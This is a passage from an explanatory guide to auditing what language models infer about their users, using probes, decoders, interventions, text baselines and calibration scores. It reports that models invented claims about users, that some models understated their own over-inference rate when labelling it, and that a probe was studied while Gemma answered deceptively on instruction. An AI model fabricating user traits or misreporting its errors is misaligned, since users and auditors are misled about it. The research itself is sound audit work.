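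The probe's reading changed immediately when the switch was announced, and within two turns on average when it wasn't. For a switch to an adolescent, it changed immediately either way. This suggests that the model revises its estimate quickly, but the probe may have been detecting the topic instead, since a memo about project deadlines would look adult to almost any classifier. A better test would keep the topic the same and change only the person.

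The study also checked whether the model could report the age group that the probe had read. Asked to choose among the four groups, the model overwhelmingly answered "child", whoever the user was. In a second version, each age group had a random six-character code, and the model also did poorly at including the right code in its reply. Both scores improved when the researcher pushed the activations toward the user's true age group. The improvement on the direct question is weak evidence, because pushing a model toward "adult" may just make it more likely to write the word "adult". The codes are a better test because they have no connection with age. But the intervention supplied the correct answer in both versions, so the improvement shows that the model could use an age estimate it was given, without establishing that it had one before.

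Estimates that a system writes down may be much slower to change. In a small pilot with two simulated users, Sun and colleagues had 12 models keep a written profile over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 started from three facts and ended with more than 120 inferred attributes. The five models whose profiles grew fastest dropped 0.4% to 5% of their entries from one round to the next, while two small models dropped 70% to 82%. The models had instructions to keep earlier attributes, which accounts for some of the growth. Still, if the dinosaur boy's mother used an assistant with such a profile, it might list her as a child long after the activations had stopped indicating that.

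An auditor should therefore take a reading just before each answer that matters. Suppose the assistant suggests long-term arrangements in its second reply, and Alice mentions in her fourth message that she only has a cold. A reading at the end of the conversation could miss the estimate that produced the suggestion.

### Probe, decoder or description

The choice depends mostly on how much the auditor already knows. A probe is best for a question the auditor will ask many times, such as whether the model infers that the user is a minor. It needs so little computing that it can run on every message. Because it is only a weighted sum, it also has less capacity than a language model to add information that isn't in the activations. But it needs labeled conversations for each attribute, and it often fails when the format changes. In tests by Choi and colleagues, probes trained on synthetic examples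 did worse on the other datasets than decoders trained on the same examples.

A decoder is useful when an auditor has a list of suspicions but no labeled data for most of them. Once trained, it can answer questions about new attributes, and it outputs probabilities that the auditor can compare with the model's revealed beliefs. The auditor should ask each question in several wordings, with "no estimate" as an option, and should also test the decoder on conversations that contain nothing relevant, to see how often it still gives an estimate.

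Open descriptions are the most useful method when something odd has happened and nobody knows why, but they also take by far the most computation. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens (words or word fragments) for every activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every position in a conversation longer than about 10,000 tokens. An auditor therefore has to choose which positions to examine, and may choose the wrong ones.

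The three methods also work well in sequence. For the sick-leave emails, an auditor could read descriptions from a few dozen conversations and notice that they often present illness as lasting. A decoder could then estimate how often the model infers that the user is chronically ill across several thousand conversations. If this inference were common, the auditor could train a probe to detect it, using labels from the model's answers to follow-up requests. Labels from the decoder's readings would be easier to collect, but the probe would then learn the decoder's mistakes as well.

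## Checking that the reading is the model's own inference

A probe can identify a user's gender 94% of the time without showing that the language model inferred it. The wording of the conversation may reveal the gender, so a classifier with no access to the model could do just as well. The probe may work only on the artificial conversations it was trained on. Or the activations may contain the information, but the model may not use it when writing its answers. In each case, an auditor who assesses whether the inference was reasonable may be judging a conclusion the model never drew.

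### When the text gives the answer away

If a user writes "my husband and I", those words leave a trace in the activations, and a probe can learn to detect it. An auditor should therefore test how well a much simpler program does with the text alone before crediting the model with an inference.

*How High Is 0.6?* defines three terms for this comparison. The floor is the score that simple features of the text already reach. The ceiling is the best score anyone could reach from the full input, and the headroom is the gap between the two. The normalized score is the share of the headroom that the probe recovers:

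normalized score = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A score of 0 means the probe does only as well as the simple features, and a score of 1 means it recovers everything the input can reveal. A negative score means it does worse than the simple features.

The paper applies this to the role-played conversations from the original study by Chen and colleagues. Its floor comes from a classifier that uses only weighted counts of words, word pairs and strings of two to four characters. These are the accuracies:

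| Attribute | Chance | Text-only floor | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

For gender, with the ceiling set to 1, the reading probe's normalized score is (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92) = 0.02 / 0.08 = 0.25, or 0.27 without rounding the inputs. The probe therefore closes about a quarter of the gap between the floor, which comes from counting words and characters, and the ceiling. This estimate is uncertain because the 95% confidence interval for the floor runs from 0.89 to 0.94, which would put the score anywhere from 0.45 down to zero. With the floor this close to the ceiling, the raw accuracies are a better guide than the normalized score. The control probes, which suit an audit better, fall below the floor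 on every attribute.

The text-only classifier did about as well when it saw only the user's messages, so the cues are in what the role-played user writes. When it was trained on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested on ones written by Llama, its accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90, presumably because it had partly learned how GPT-3.5 plays a teenager or a woman. An auditor who can't get real conversations should at least have a different model write the test set.

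These results don't show that Llama lacked a user model, as the paper notes. The chatbots wrote these conversations to reflect the attribute, so the text would reveal it whether or not Llama had inferred anything. Finding out whether it had requires conversations with less obvious cues.

The ceiling is harder to estimate than the floor. Setting it to 1 assumes that a perfect reader could always identify the attribute. That is surely wrong for real users, since even Alice's sick-leave email doesn't settle her age. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, the large open model Kimi K2.6 guessed seven attributes of real users from their conversations. It did better than always naming the most common group for only two of them, gender and English proficiency. If the ceiling is that low, a poor probe score is weak evidence against a user model. Setting the ceiling too high makes the normalized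 score too low. A weak text classifier makes it too high, but the two errors may not cancel.

If the label is the model's own answer about the user instead of the truth, the ceiling is 1, because the model computes that answer from the text and the text determines it completely. But a high floor then has a second explanation. Counting words may predict the model's answer because the model relies on the same words, as it might with "husband".

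Probes for other properties have easily outperformed classifiers that use only the text. *How High Is 0.6?* re-examines one case in which researchers trained a probe for truth on statements comparing numbers and tested it on statements about Spanish–English translations. The probe scored 0.97, while a text classifier trained the same way scored 0.49, about chance, because wording learned from number comparisons doesn't help with translations. An auditor could test an age probe similarly by training it on conversations about work and testing it on conversations about cooking. The auditor could also train one classifier on the text features alone and another on the text features plus the activations, then measure how much the activations add.

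### Staged cues and natural conversations

Holmov and colleagues tested how well probes trained on staged conversations work on natural ones. They wrote four fixed statements for each value of 13 attributes and put them before everyday requests. For example, one user says "I don't have much money" and then asks why people have to file tax returns. Probes trained on these messages scored 0.99 macro F1 for Llama-3.1-8B when the requests were new, but 0.43 on natural conversations, where chance is about 0.34. The scores fell from 0.98 to 0.39 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.98 to 0.40 for OLMo-3-7B.

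The high scores were easy to get, because the test messages reused the four statements and a probe could succeed by recognizing them. For their own method, Belief Self-Distillation, the researchers used no staged cues and no labels from people. It works like this:

1. After each conversation, ask the model multiple-choice questions about the user, such as whether the user's income is low, middle or high. Use at least four versions of each question, with the options in different positions, and average the probabilities. The result is the model's "belief", whether or not it is true.
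2. Take two frozen copies of the model. The first reads the conversation, and the second sees only a question about the user.
3. Compress the first copy's activations at one layer from 4,096 numbers to 128. Convert these back and add them to the second copy's activations.
4. Train the two conversions, and nothing else, until the second copy's answers match the beliefs from the first step.

The second copy does not receive the conversation, so any information it uses about the user has to come through the 128 numbers. The training set had about 50,000 conversations, a mixture of real chats and prompts written to get around models' safety rules. On natural conversations, probes on the 128 numbers scored 0.67, and probes on the full activations scored 0.70 using the same beliefs as labels. The two kinds of probe did about equally well on the staged messages.

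The comparison puts the staged probes at a slight disadvantage. The natural conversations were labeled with the model's multiple-choice answers. The new probes were trained to predict those answers, while the staged probes were trained to predict what the user had said. Some of the drop from 0.99 may therefore come from the change of label rather than the change of conversation. Either way, the staged probes predicted the model's beliefs poorly.

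A more serious problem is that the model was forced to choose these beliefs from a fixed set of options. The options for gender were male, female and non-binary, with none for "unclear from the conversation". Answers to different versions of a question matched the majority answer only 72% to 78% of the time on average, although agreement was above 90% for the user's intent. Llama also chose "university" as the education level in 94% of conversations, so a probe that always gave that answer would be highly accurate but have a low macro F1.

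The answers also depend heavily on a default. Holmov and colleagues found that the 128 numbers for different users were much alike, with an average similarity to the overall mean of about 0.9, where 1 means the same direction. They estimate that only about 20% is specific to the user. The mean represents the middle-income European man that all three models default to, and the researchers think it probably reflects the conversations they used. A reading of "European" for Alice might therefore come from this default rather than from anything in her email. As with revealed beliefs, the auditor needs a baseline from conversations with no relevant cues. The default may still be worth auditing separately if it changes the answers people get.

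### Information that the model holds but does not use

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, studied whether language models can tell if a person or an AI wrote a text. The texts were in German and included chat messages that students had written for the study and never published. Probes on six open models separated the human texts from the AI ones well, as did simple classifiers based on word sequences. When the models themselves were asked, they did not separate the texts well and often rated the human texts as more likely to be AI-written than the AI texts. The training that turns a raw model into an assistant made the answers worse on average.

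The same kind of training helped with another question, whether a negated statement is true. Probes could read the truth almost perfectly in every model, but several raw models answered poorly until assistant training fixed this. Information that one version of a model doesn't use may therefore affect the next version's answers, so an auditor can't assume that a result still holds after an update.

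To find out whether a model uses an estimate, the auditor has to change that estimate. Holmov and colleagues did this by averaging the 128 numbers separately for two groups, for example users the model believed to be male and users it believed to be female, and adding the difference between the averages to the activations. They tested 86 such changes on 50 cases each and counted how often the model's multiple-choice answer about the user changed. They compared the results with those from the ordinary method, which uses the difference between average uncompressed activations, and from random changes of the same size.

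| Model | Belief Self-Distillation | Ordinary steering | Random change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

The random changes are an essential control because almost any change to Qwen's activations alters more than a quarter of its answers, so its 51% is less impressive than it looks. As a further control, the researchers kept the 128 numbers but converted them back into activations randomly. The trained conversion did better for 85 of the 86 changes in Llama, but only for 62 in Qwen and 71 in OLMo.

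When the researchers changed one attribute in Llama, the answers about the other 12 also changed 37% of the time. So if an auditor lowers the model's estimate that Alice is chronically ill and the model stops suggesting long-term arrangements, the cause could be a change in its estimate of her stress or income. Some of this leakage may reflect real links in the model, for example between income and education, but we can't tell from the 37% figure how much comes from such links and how much from an imprecise intervention.

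In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) call an intervention complete if it fully changes the target property and selective if it leaves other properties alone. They tested six methods on BERT, an older language model, with sentences such as "the boy with the keys [blank] the door", where the model has to choose between "lock" and "locks". Each method was meant to change whether the model treated the subject as singular or plural. Separate probes, trained on other sentences, then checked whether that had changed and whether the number of the nearby noun, "keys", had stayed the same. There was a trade-off between completeness and selectivity, and no method was reliable at every layer. Methods that replaced one value with another did better than methods meant to delete the property. This was a test of grammar in a small model, so the ranking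 may not hold for a property such as a user's age, but the two criteria apply there too.

An intervention can also change the probe's reading while barely changing the model's behavior. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a probe for truth in Google's Gemma 2 while the model was instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They split the activations into thousands of components and ranked them twice, once by their weight in the probe and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The tops of the two lists overlapped by only about 12%. Removing components that appeared on both lists reversed between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing components that mattered only to the probe reversed just 6%, even though it changed the probe's reading the most, and removing random components reversed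 1%. The researchers also checked that the model still answered "True" or "False" every time, because damaging the model could also change its answers.

The 78% for Llama is for answers to questions about the user, the same kind that the method trained on. An auditor usually cares about other behavior, such as refusals, which also depended partly on the inferred intent in the same study.

Yan and colleagues tested film recommendations. In one test with Qwen, the conversations contained cues to both race and age. Removing the component for race cut the share of race-associated films by about 13 percentage points, while removing a random component changed it by 0.1 points. The effect was much larger than the random control's, but it was not selective, because the share of age-associated films also fell by about 10 points. In Mistral, removing the component for gender cut the share of gender-associated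 films by 17 points and left the share of race-associated films almost unchanged. Across 18 combinations of model and cues, the share of targeted films fell significantly in seven, and the share of the other kind stayed the same in only three of those seven.

Even the clean cases don't prove that the model inferred who the user was. If a conversation mentions Kwanzaa, a model might recommend related films because of the topic, without estimating the user's race. Yan and colleagues say that their test can't separate these explanations.

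The topic of a conversation can affect a model's answer far more than the user's demographic group does. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* added questions about salary to real conversations. Gemma's recommended salaries differed by an average of $1,678 between users from the same group who had discussed different topics, and by $1,681 between users from different groups who had discussed different topics. But groups differ in what they talk about. Younger users discussed job searches more often, and those conversations led to lower recommended salaries. An auditor who found that a probe could predict age, and that younger users got lower figures, might wrongly conclude that the model had inferred their age and acted on it.

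### The minimum an auditor should demand

The auditor should choose the layer, the strength of the intervention and the threshold for success on one set of conversations and report results from another. After that, a reading should pass at least these checks:

1. The probe beats a text-only classifier trained on the same conversations and labels. If it doesn't, its accuracy is not evidence for or against a user model.
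2. The probe works on natural conversations, with labels from the model's own behavior. It should also give no more than the default reading when the conversation contains no relevant cues.
3. Changing the estimate changes the answer under audit, with the user's words left exactly as they were. A changed answer to "how old is this user?" is not enough.
4. Random changes of the same size have much less effect, and so do changes to an unrelated attribute.
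5. A separate probe confirms that the target estimate moved, and the auditor reports how much the other estimates moved with it.
6. The model still works normally. In the film study, scores on a general knowledge test fell by at most 2.8 points even at the strongest setting.

For Alice, lowering the estimate of chronic illness should remove the suggestion of long-term arrangements from her email, but a random change or a lower estimate of her seniority should not. The rest of the email should stay much the same.

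### What can still be wrong

A reading that passes all six checks can still be mislabeled. Holmov and colleagues found that the directions for good intentions, trust in AI, tolerance of errors and a friendly manner were almost the same, with an average similarity of 0.91. A probe labeled "intent" may therefore detect a general impression that the user is pleasant. Similarly, a "chronically ill" reading might reflect a general impression that someone is struggling. Adding more attributes to the leakage test would help, but auditors can only test the alternatives they think of.

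A successful intervention shows that the model can use an estimate, but does not prove that it did so in a particular conversation. Strong interventions may also push activations into states that no real user would produce. In the film study, the strongest setting subtracted five times the amount of the component originally present. For a single case such as Alice's, a better test starts from the estimate in her conversation and moves it only as far as the default.

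A reading that fails the causal test may still be the model's own inference. The model may hold the estimate in several layers, so that changing it in one layer has little effect. Yan and colleagues did not check whether a probe could still read the attribute after they removed its component.

All the models in these intervention studies are small, with at most 9 billion parameters, and the results already differ a lot between them. The tests also don't show which part of the conversation led to the estimate. If a model does treat Alice as chronically ill, the reason could be that she wrote "again", or it could be her first name.

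## Testing whether the evidence supports the inference

An auditor can experiment on the model to find out which of Alice's words led it to treat her as chronically ill. To judge whether those words justify the conclusion, the auditor also needs facts about how users write.

### Changing one thing at a time

An August 2026 experiment used minimal pairs to measure how small changes in wording affect a model's estimates of the user. The experimenter created 520 pairs by editing 48 neutral messages on everyday subjects such as travel, cooking and tech support. Each edit made one change, such as adding an emoji, slang, a word about price or an outright statement about the user. The experimenter then ran probes for age, gender, education, socioeconomic status and mood on both versions of each message in Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model.

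Emoji affected the predicted gender more than any other edit, including outright statements. Adding one emoji changed the prediction in 15% of the relevant messages, always from male to female. Typos lowered the predicted education level in 8% of pairs, while switching from American to British spelling had almost no effect on any prediction. Luxury words such as "five-star" changed the predicted socioeconomic status in 6 of 10 pairs, but budget words such as "cheapest" did so in only 1 of 16. This difference may be reasonable, since many rich people look for cheap flights but few poor people book five-star hotels.

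The experimenter repeated the test on three larger open models from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families. All 31 main effects had the same direction as in the first model, although the size of the emoji effect varied by more than a factor of two. This agreement may be weaker evidence than it looks, because the probes replicate those of Chen and colleagues and so were presumably trained on role-played users. If a chatbot playing a woman uses more emoji than real women do, the probes for all four models would learn the same exaggeration.

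In one case the experimenter also looked at the model's answer. A user asked how to stay calm during turbulence on a nine-hour flight, and the probe classified the user as male with a score of 0.88. Adding one emoji changed the classification to female with a score of 0.90, and the answer included more about anxiety and reassurance. When the experimenter kept the emoji but shifted the model's internal estimate back toward male, the extra reassurance disappeared. This is a single example, but it suggests that the estimate affected the answer.

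### How much an emoji can prove

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence supports a claim. For an emoji and the claim that the user is a woman, it is the share of women's messages that contain an emoji divided by the share of men's messages that do. Multiplying the odds before the evidence by this ratio gives the odds after it:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

In the turbulence example, the odds that the user was a woman went from 0.12/0.88, or about 0.136, to 0.90/0.10, or 9, a 66-fold increase. If we take the readings at face value, the shift is justified only if an emoji is 66 times as common among women as among men in messages like this one.

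An auditor could refute the ratio of 66 with very little data. Women can use emoji in at most 100% of their messages, so a ratio of 66 requires that men use them in at most 1.5% of theirs. If a count found emoji in 5% of men's messages, the ratio could not exceed 20.

However, the turbulence message is an extreme case. It shifted the gender reading by about 4.2 in log odds (the natural logarithm of the odds), while the average emoji shifted it by 0.62, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.9. Women may well use emoji twice as often as men in some kinds of message, so the typical shift could be well supported. The auditor would still have to explain why the same sort of edit had a much larger effect in a question about a frightening flight.

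Family words gave stranger results:

| Wording | Reading for "male" | Odds, male to female | Implied ratio, compared with a neutral question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 0.94 | 16 to 1 | n/a |
| "As a dad of three" | 0.996 | 249 to 1 | 16 toward male |
| "As a mum of three" | about 0.50 | 1 to 1 | 16 toward female |
| "My wife and I" | 0.95 | 19 to 1 | 1.2 toward male |
| "My husband and I" | 0.97 | 32 to 1 | 2.1 toward male |

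Hardly any men call themselves a mum of three, so the true ratio must be far higher than 16. With a ratio of 1,000, the reading would have gone from 0.94 male to about 0.98 female. But the phrase only cancelled out the male default, so the probe reacted too weakly to near-conclusive evidence. It perhaps reacted too strongly to an emoji. "My husband and I" moved the reading slightly the wrong way. The experimenter doubts that this result would replicate, because each reading comes from a single phrase, but the word "husband" may have pushed the reading toward "male".

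These figures are only rough measures of the model's beliefs. A probe's formula always produces a number between 0 and 1, but the probe was trained to tell two groups apart, not to report the probability the model assigns. Fitting the probe with a stronger penalty on large weights would pull its outputs toward the middle, so a ratio of 66 might become 10 without any change in the language model. An auditor should therefore check the size of a shift against the model's answers to follow-up requests before calling it excessive.

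The true ratio has to come from real usage. An operator could take messages from users who have stated their gender, keep only those about similar subjects, and count how many contain the emoji. Suppose 12% of women's messages and 6% of men's do. The ratio is then 2, and a reading of 0.88 male should fall only to 0.79. If half the product's users are women, the reading should have started at 0.5, and the emoji would bring it to 0.67 female. Counts from another app or country could give a different ratio, because people's habits differ.

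*Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) also compares probe readings with real statistics, but for jobs rather than emoji. In each test message, the user mentioned one of 50 occupations and nothing else about themselves. In the three larger models, the gender readings closely followed the actual share of women in each occupation (rank correlations of 0.79 to 0.87). The readings for socioeconomic class followed wages less closely (0.40 to 0.70).

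A rank correlation checks only the order of the occupations. A model could get a perfect score while being far too sure about individual users, for example if it read an occupation with 60% women as 95% female and another with 90% women as 99.9% female. The readings may also reflect what people write about occupations more than who works in them. For OLMo, whose training text is public, the readings correlated at about 0.80 with the share of women among the people described in that text as doing each job.

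Even a well-supported estimate of gender may not justify recommending an occupation based on it. When Bouchaud and Ramaciotti put a sport in the assistant's notes about the user, GPT-5 recommended stereotypically male occupations more often if the sport was associated with men. A sport can be fair evidence of someone's gender, but it is very little evidence of whether they should become a banker or a nurse.

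### When the user has already said who they are

A user's own statement should normally outweigh any number of hints. In Neplenbroek and colleagues' scripted conversations, six rounds of stereotyped topics sometimes overrode the user's statement, for example when a man asked about clothing design.

Gemma often inferred the group the stereotypes suggested instead of the one the user had stated. For white users, non-binary users and users with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests, the probe's reading matched the stereotyped group in 56% to 74% of conversations and the stated group in only 24% to 39%. Llama and OLMo kept to the stated group more often, with gender as the main exception. The researchers also started a sentence about the user and checked which group the model ranked as the most likely next word. This measure, which doesn't depend on the probes, also showed that the stereotypes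 had a significant effect on Gemma.

Likelihood ratios that would justify Gemma's readings are hard to find. Suppose each of the six topics is twice as common in the stereotyped group as in the stated one. If the topics were independent, their combined ratio would be 2⁶ = 64. The real figure would usually be lower because the topics are related. Someone who likes one Japanese dish, for example, is more likely to mention another. "I am a man" is probably hundreds of times more common from men than from women, except in fiction and role-play. People also ask about things for other reasons, such as buying a present, which further weakens the evidence from the topics.

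Gemma's answers changed as well. When users made requests that depended on gender without asking about it, the share of answers that mentioned the stereotyped gender rose by 7.8 to 26.3 percentage points. The model also became less likely to name the user's race when asked directly, although the user had stated it a few messages earlier.

Neplenbroek and colleagues largely repaired this by pushing the activations toward the group the user had named. But when the user had not named a group, pushing them toward "no information" generally failed, and answers to indirect requests mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. It may be easier to replace a model's wrong estimate with a fact the user stated than to stop the model from making an estimate.

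### The same identity, cued in different ways

If a model first infers who the user is and then adapts its answer, different cues to the same identity should shift the answer in the same direction. A weak cue such as a first name should shift it less than a statement such as "I am a woman".

*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six cues to a user's group across seven models. Four of the cues gave the user's name or stated the group, in either the hidden instructions or the user's message. The other two put an earlier conversation before the question, written by a real person from that group or by a language model. The questions included medical and legal advice, salaries, and Reddit disputes about who was in the wrong. Across all questions, the results with different cues were very similar, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.96.

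Most of that similarity probably comes from the questions themselves. A model that advises nearly everyone with chest pain to see a doctor will produce a high correlation whatever it infers about them. The researchers therefore also looked for significant differences between groups in 24 combinations, each pairing a task with age, gender or race. Names in the hidden instructions produced such differences in 1 of the 24 combinations, while group labels in the user's message produced them in 20. Real conversations, the most natural cue, produced them in 9, and at least one other cue gave exactly the same differences in only 2 of those 9.

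Some of this variation is reasonable. A user who writes "I am 60" before asking about a symptom may want the model to take their age into account, and models did recommend medical attention more often to older users who stated their age. But in the Reddit disputes and in essays on political issues, the gap between Black and white users reversed when the cue was an explicit label instead of earlier conversations, which a difference in the strength of the cues can't explain.

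Such reversals are common. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested three models on health, salary and legal questions, using 14.8 million prompts. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, at least one cue to race favored Black users while another favored white users, by more than chance would explain. Cues to gender also conflicted in eight of the nine. An auditor who relied on a single cue would have reported a direction that disagreed with most of the other cues 32% of the time for race and 23% for gender.

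The researchers then asked the models to name the user's race, with "unknown" as an option. Llama and GPT-5.2 identified Black users more than 99% of the time when the prompt stated their race, but less than 2% of the time from an earlier conversation. OLMo never identified a user as Black from African American English, yet its advice changed more with that dialect than any other model's did. So an answer can change with the user's wording even if the model draws no measurable conclusion about the user. An auditor who accused OLMo of an unsupported inference about race would misdescribe the problem, although users would still get different advice.

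An auditor should test several natural cues and report the results for each separately. If only one cue has an effect, the model may be reacting to something that accompanies it, such as the length or difficulty of the text. Tonneau and colleagues found that a standard measure of reading difficulty predicted the answers in all nine combinations.

### Guessing from a neutral question

Some messages contain no cue to the user's identity. *DAIQ* gave models 212 questions of this kind, such as "How do I improve my credit score?", and asked them for the writer's gender, race, income level, location and education level. GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-4 guessed almost every time, while GPT-5 almost always declined. When models guessed, they mostly described an educated, well-off white man in a city.

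The prompt encouraged these guesses. It instructed the model to look for clues and choose the best option, and it offered only two options per attribute, such as "White" or "Black", with no "unknown". A model that picked one may have been following instructions, though GPT-5's results show that a model could still decline. In a second version, the researchers added "unknown" and told the models not to rely on stereotypes. Most of the guesses disappeared, although some about education remained. Because the researchers made both changes at once, we can't tell which mattered more.

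*DAIQ* treats every guess as a failure, on the grounds that the questions contain no demographic information and that a human annotator would abstain. The researchers removed questions with names, pronouns and cultural references, but they could not remove the topics. One question asks how teachers can make online learning more engaging. The writer may well be a teacher, and teachers usually have degrees, so "high education" is a fairly reasonable guess. The cruise question is weaker evidence about its writer. Many human annotators would presumably also choose an option if the form offered nothing else.

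When a user's question reveals nothing about a trait, a model can still use the base rate, the share of all users who have the trait. If 80% of a product's users live in cities, "80% likely to be urban" is a sound estimate for a user when nothing else is known about them. Ignoring the conversation can even work better than using it. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Kimi K2.6's guesses about real users' education scored 33 out of 100, while always naming the largest group would have scored 60.

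But a base rate, like the headcount at Cohen's rodeo, doesn't justify telling one user where she lives. So the premise of *DAIQ* is sound for flat statements about a person and wrong for probabilities. A fairer test would have the model give probabilities and compare them with the real user population. An answer of 80% for "urban" would pass, and 99% would fail. The explanations would also fail, because calling a question male-sounding on the grounds that it is technical amounts to claiming that the text contains evidence.

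### Claims that nobody asked the model to check

Models may be more careless when they are busy with another task. Sun and colleagues built a benchmark, MirageBench, to measure this. It has 150 invented users, and the model knows exactly three facts about each, such as that she works at a startup, went rock climbing and has a cat. The model then performs six tasks, including writing a dating profile and choosing a birthday gift. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.7, extracts every claim about the user from the answers and puts it in one of four categories:

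| Category | Meaning | Example | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Repeats what the user said | Enjoys rock climbing, from a message about going climbing | 26% |
| Reasonable | Goes one common-sense step further | May be a night owl, from a message about watching anime until 4 a.m. | 33% |
| Stereotype | Relies on a group instead of the individual | Has a modern, functional apartment, because she is a software engineer | 11% |
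| Fabricated | Has no support | Wants a partner who shares her passion for adventure | 31% |

The last two count as over-inference. The 12 models produced 143,616 claims, and their over-inference rates ranged from 35% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) to 49% (Qwen3-8B). Most over-inferences were inventions rather than stereotypes. Stereotypes were less common for users who defied expectations, such as a kindergarten teacher who knits and lifts 500 pounds, perhaps because no common stereotype fits such a person.

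One human annotator, who couldn't see the judge's labels, classified 400 of the claims. The annotator and the judge agreed on the exact category 90% of the time and on whether a claim went too far 95% of the time. The judge was more lenient in 14 of the 20 disagreements on the second question. Agreement was high, but because both used the same written definitions, it shows only that two readers can apply the definitions consistently and doesn't establish that the definitions are right. It would help to repeat the test with a judge from another company, since one of the 12 models was an earlier Claude.

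The models also classified their own claims. Models with lower self-reported rates of over-inference tended to have higher rates according to the judge. Qwen3-8B's self-reported rate was 13%, against the judge's 49%, while Kimi K2.5's was 58%, against the judge's 43%. The rank correlation was −0.60, but with only 12 models its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.90 to +0.06, so there may be no real relationship. Sun and colleagues suggest that some models label more strictly than others. Whether or not the relationship is real, a low self-reported rate is not a reason to trust a model.

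### Do the tasks inflate the rate?

Some of the tasks practically require the model to invent details. In one, it must describe what it thinks the user's home looks like, and in another, it must write a convincing letter of recommendation for someone whose career it knows almost nothing about. The instructions also tell the model to be "specific and personalized". The over-inference rate was 58% for the home task and 48% for the letter task, but 27% for the birthday gift task, where the model could rely on hobbies the user had mentioned.

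The home and letter tasks also produced the longest lists of claims, so they strongly affect the overall rate. Without them, the rate falls from 42% to about 34%, which is still high, and even the gift task produced many invented claims. The choice of tasks therefore explains only part of the result.

The scoring rule also raises the rate, because the judge is not allowed to treat the user's request as evidence. If a user asks for a weekend itinerary and the answer assumes that she is planning a trip, the benchmark counts this assumption as fabricated. That seems wrong, because people who ask for itineraries usually are planning trips, and she wrote the request herself. Sun and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that an assistant cannot directly know what a user intends, but they accept that it makes the rate an upper bound for such tasks.

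An auditor should count guesses the user asked for separately from claims the model presents as knowledge. Someone who asks a model to imagine her apartment knows that "warm lighting and a few plants" is a guess, but the same words would be a fault if the assistant saved them to her profile. When the researchers asked the models only to list what they could infer from the three facts, the judge found 0.7% to 4.6% of the claims incorrect, so the models can evidently make far fewer errors when inference is the whole task.

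### Where "reasonable" ends and "stereotype" begins

The judge and the annotator disagreed about whether a claim was "reasonable" or a "stereotype" on only 8 of the 400 claims. But the examples in the definitions are harder to tell apart than this suggests. Both depend on a generalization about a group, one about people who are still watching anime at 4 a.m. and the other about people who write software. One late night is weak evidence of a habit, and the user's "oops" suggests that it might have been an exception. Meanwhile, some generalizations about occupations are very strong. A user who says she is a surgeon almost certainly has a medical degree, and nobody would call that inference a stereotype.

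The benchmark divides claims by whether they are based on evidence about the individual or about a group. Reliance on group evidence is a useful warning sign, because what a person did is often more closely connected with the conclusion than her occupation is. But this test combines two different objections. Some claims are poorly supported, like the one about the software engineer's apartment, while others are well supported but still objectionable, since the law sometimes forbids treating a person according to even a true generalization about a group. If 90% of the people in an occupation are women, a model that assumes a user in that job is a woman will usually be right, but that doesn't settle whether it should act on the assumption.

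An auditor can separate the objections by first assessing how strong the evidence is. This can be done with a likelihood ratio and a base rate where the data exist, and with several independent readers where they don't. Suppose one in ten people who write sick-leave emails like Alice's has a chronic illness, and that those people write "again" three times as often as the others. Her odds of having a chronic illness go from 1 to 9 up to 3 to 9, so the evidence supports a probability of 25%. If the model's answers imply 70%, they overstate the evidence, because reaching 70% from the same base rate would require "again" to be 21 times as common among the chronically ill as among the others.

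## Testing accuracy and confidence against the facts

If Alice turned out to be chronically ill, that wouldn't show that 25% was too low, since the estimate allowed for it. An auditor can test such estimates only on a large group. If the evidence supports 25% for each of 1,000 people who write emails like hers, about 250 of them should have a chronic illness.

### A score needs something to beat

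The simplest score is accuracy, the share of inferences that are true. It means little until the auditor compares it with a base-rate guess, which gives everyone the most common answer. In 2024, *Language Models Model Us* tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on essays from a dating site, about 300 words per person. The model got the writer's gender right 86% of the time, against 50.4% for the base-rate guess. For sexual orientation it scored 67%, well below the 93% it would have scored by answering "straight" every time.

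Accuracy also ignores how sure the model was. The Brier score takes this into account. For each inference, take the stated probability p, subtract the outcome y (1 if the inference is true, 0 if it is false), square the difference, and average the results:

Brier score = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 if the inference is true and 0 if it is false, so lower is better. Suppose an assistant infers that 200 users are parents, each time with 90% confidence, and 140 of them are. Its accuracy is 70%. The 140 true inferences contribute (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 each, or 1.4 in total, and the 60 false ones contribute 0.9² = 0.81 each, or 48.6 in total. The score is 50/200 = 0.25. The assistant would have scored the same if it had stated 50% confidence for every user, and 0.21 if it had stated 70%.

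*ConfidenceBench* (2026) notes that a model gets its best (lowest) expected Brier score only by reporting its true belief. If the real chance is q and the model states p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is the penalty for misstating the chance, and the second is the unavoidable uncertainty. For example, if q is 0.7 and p is 0.9, the penalty is 0.2² = 0.04 and the uncertainty is 0.21.

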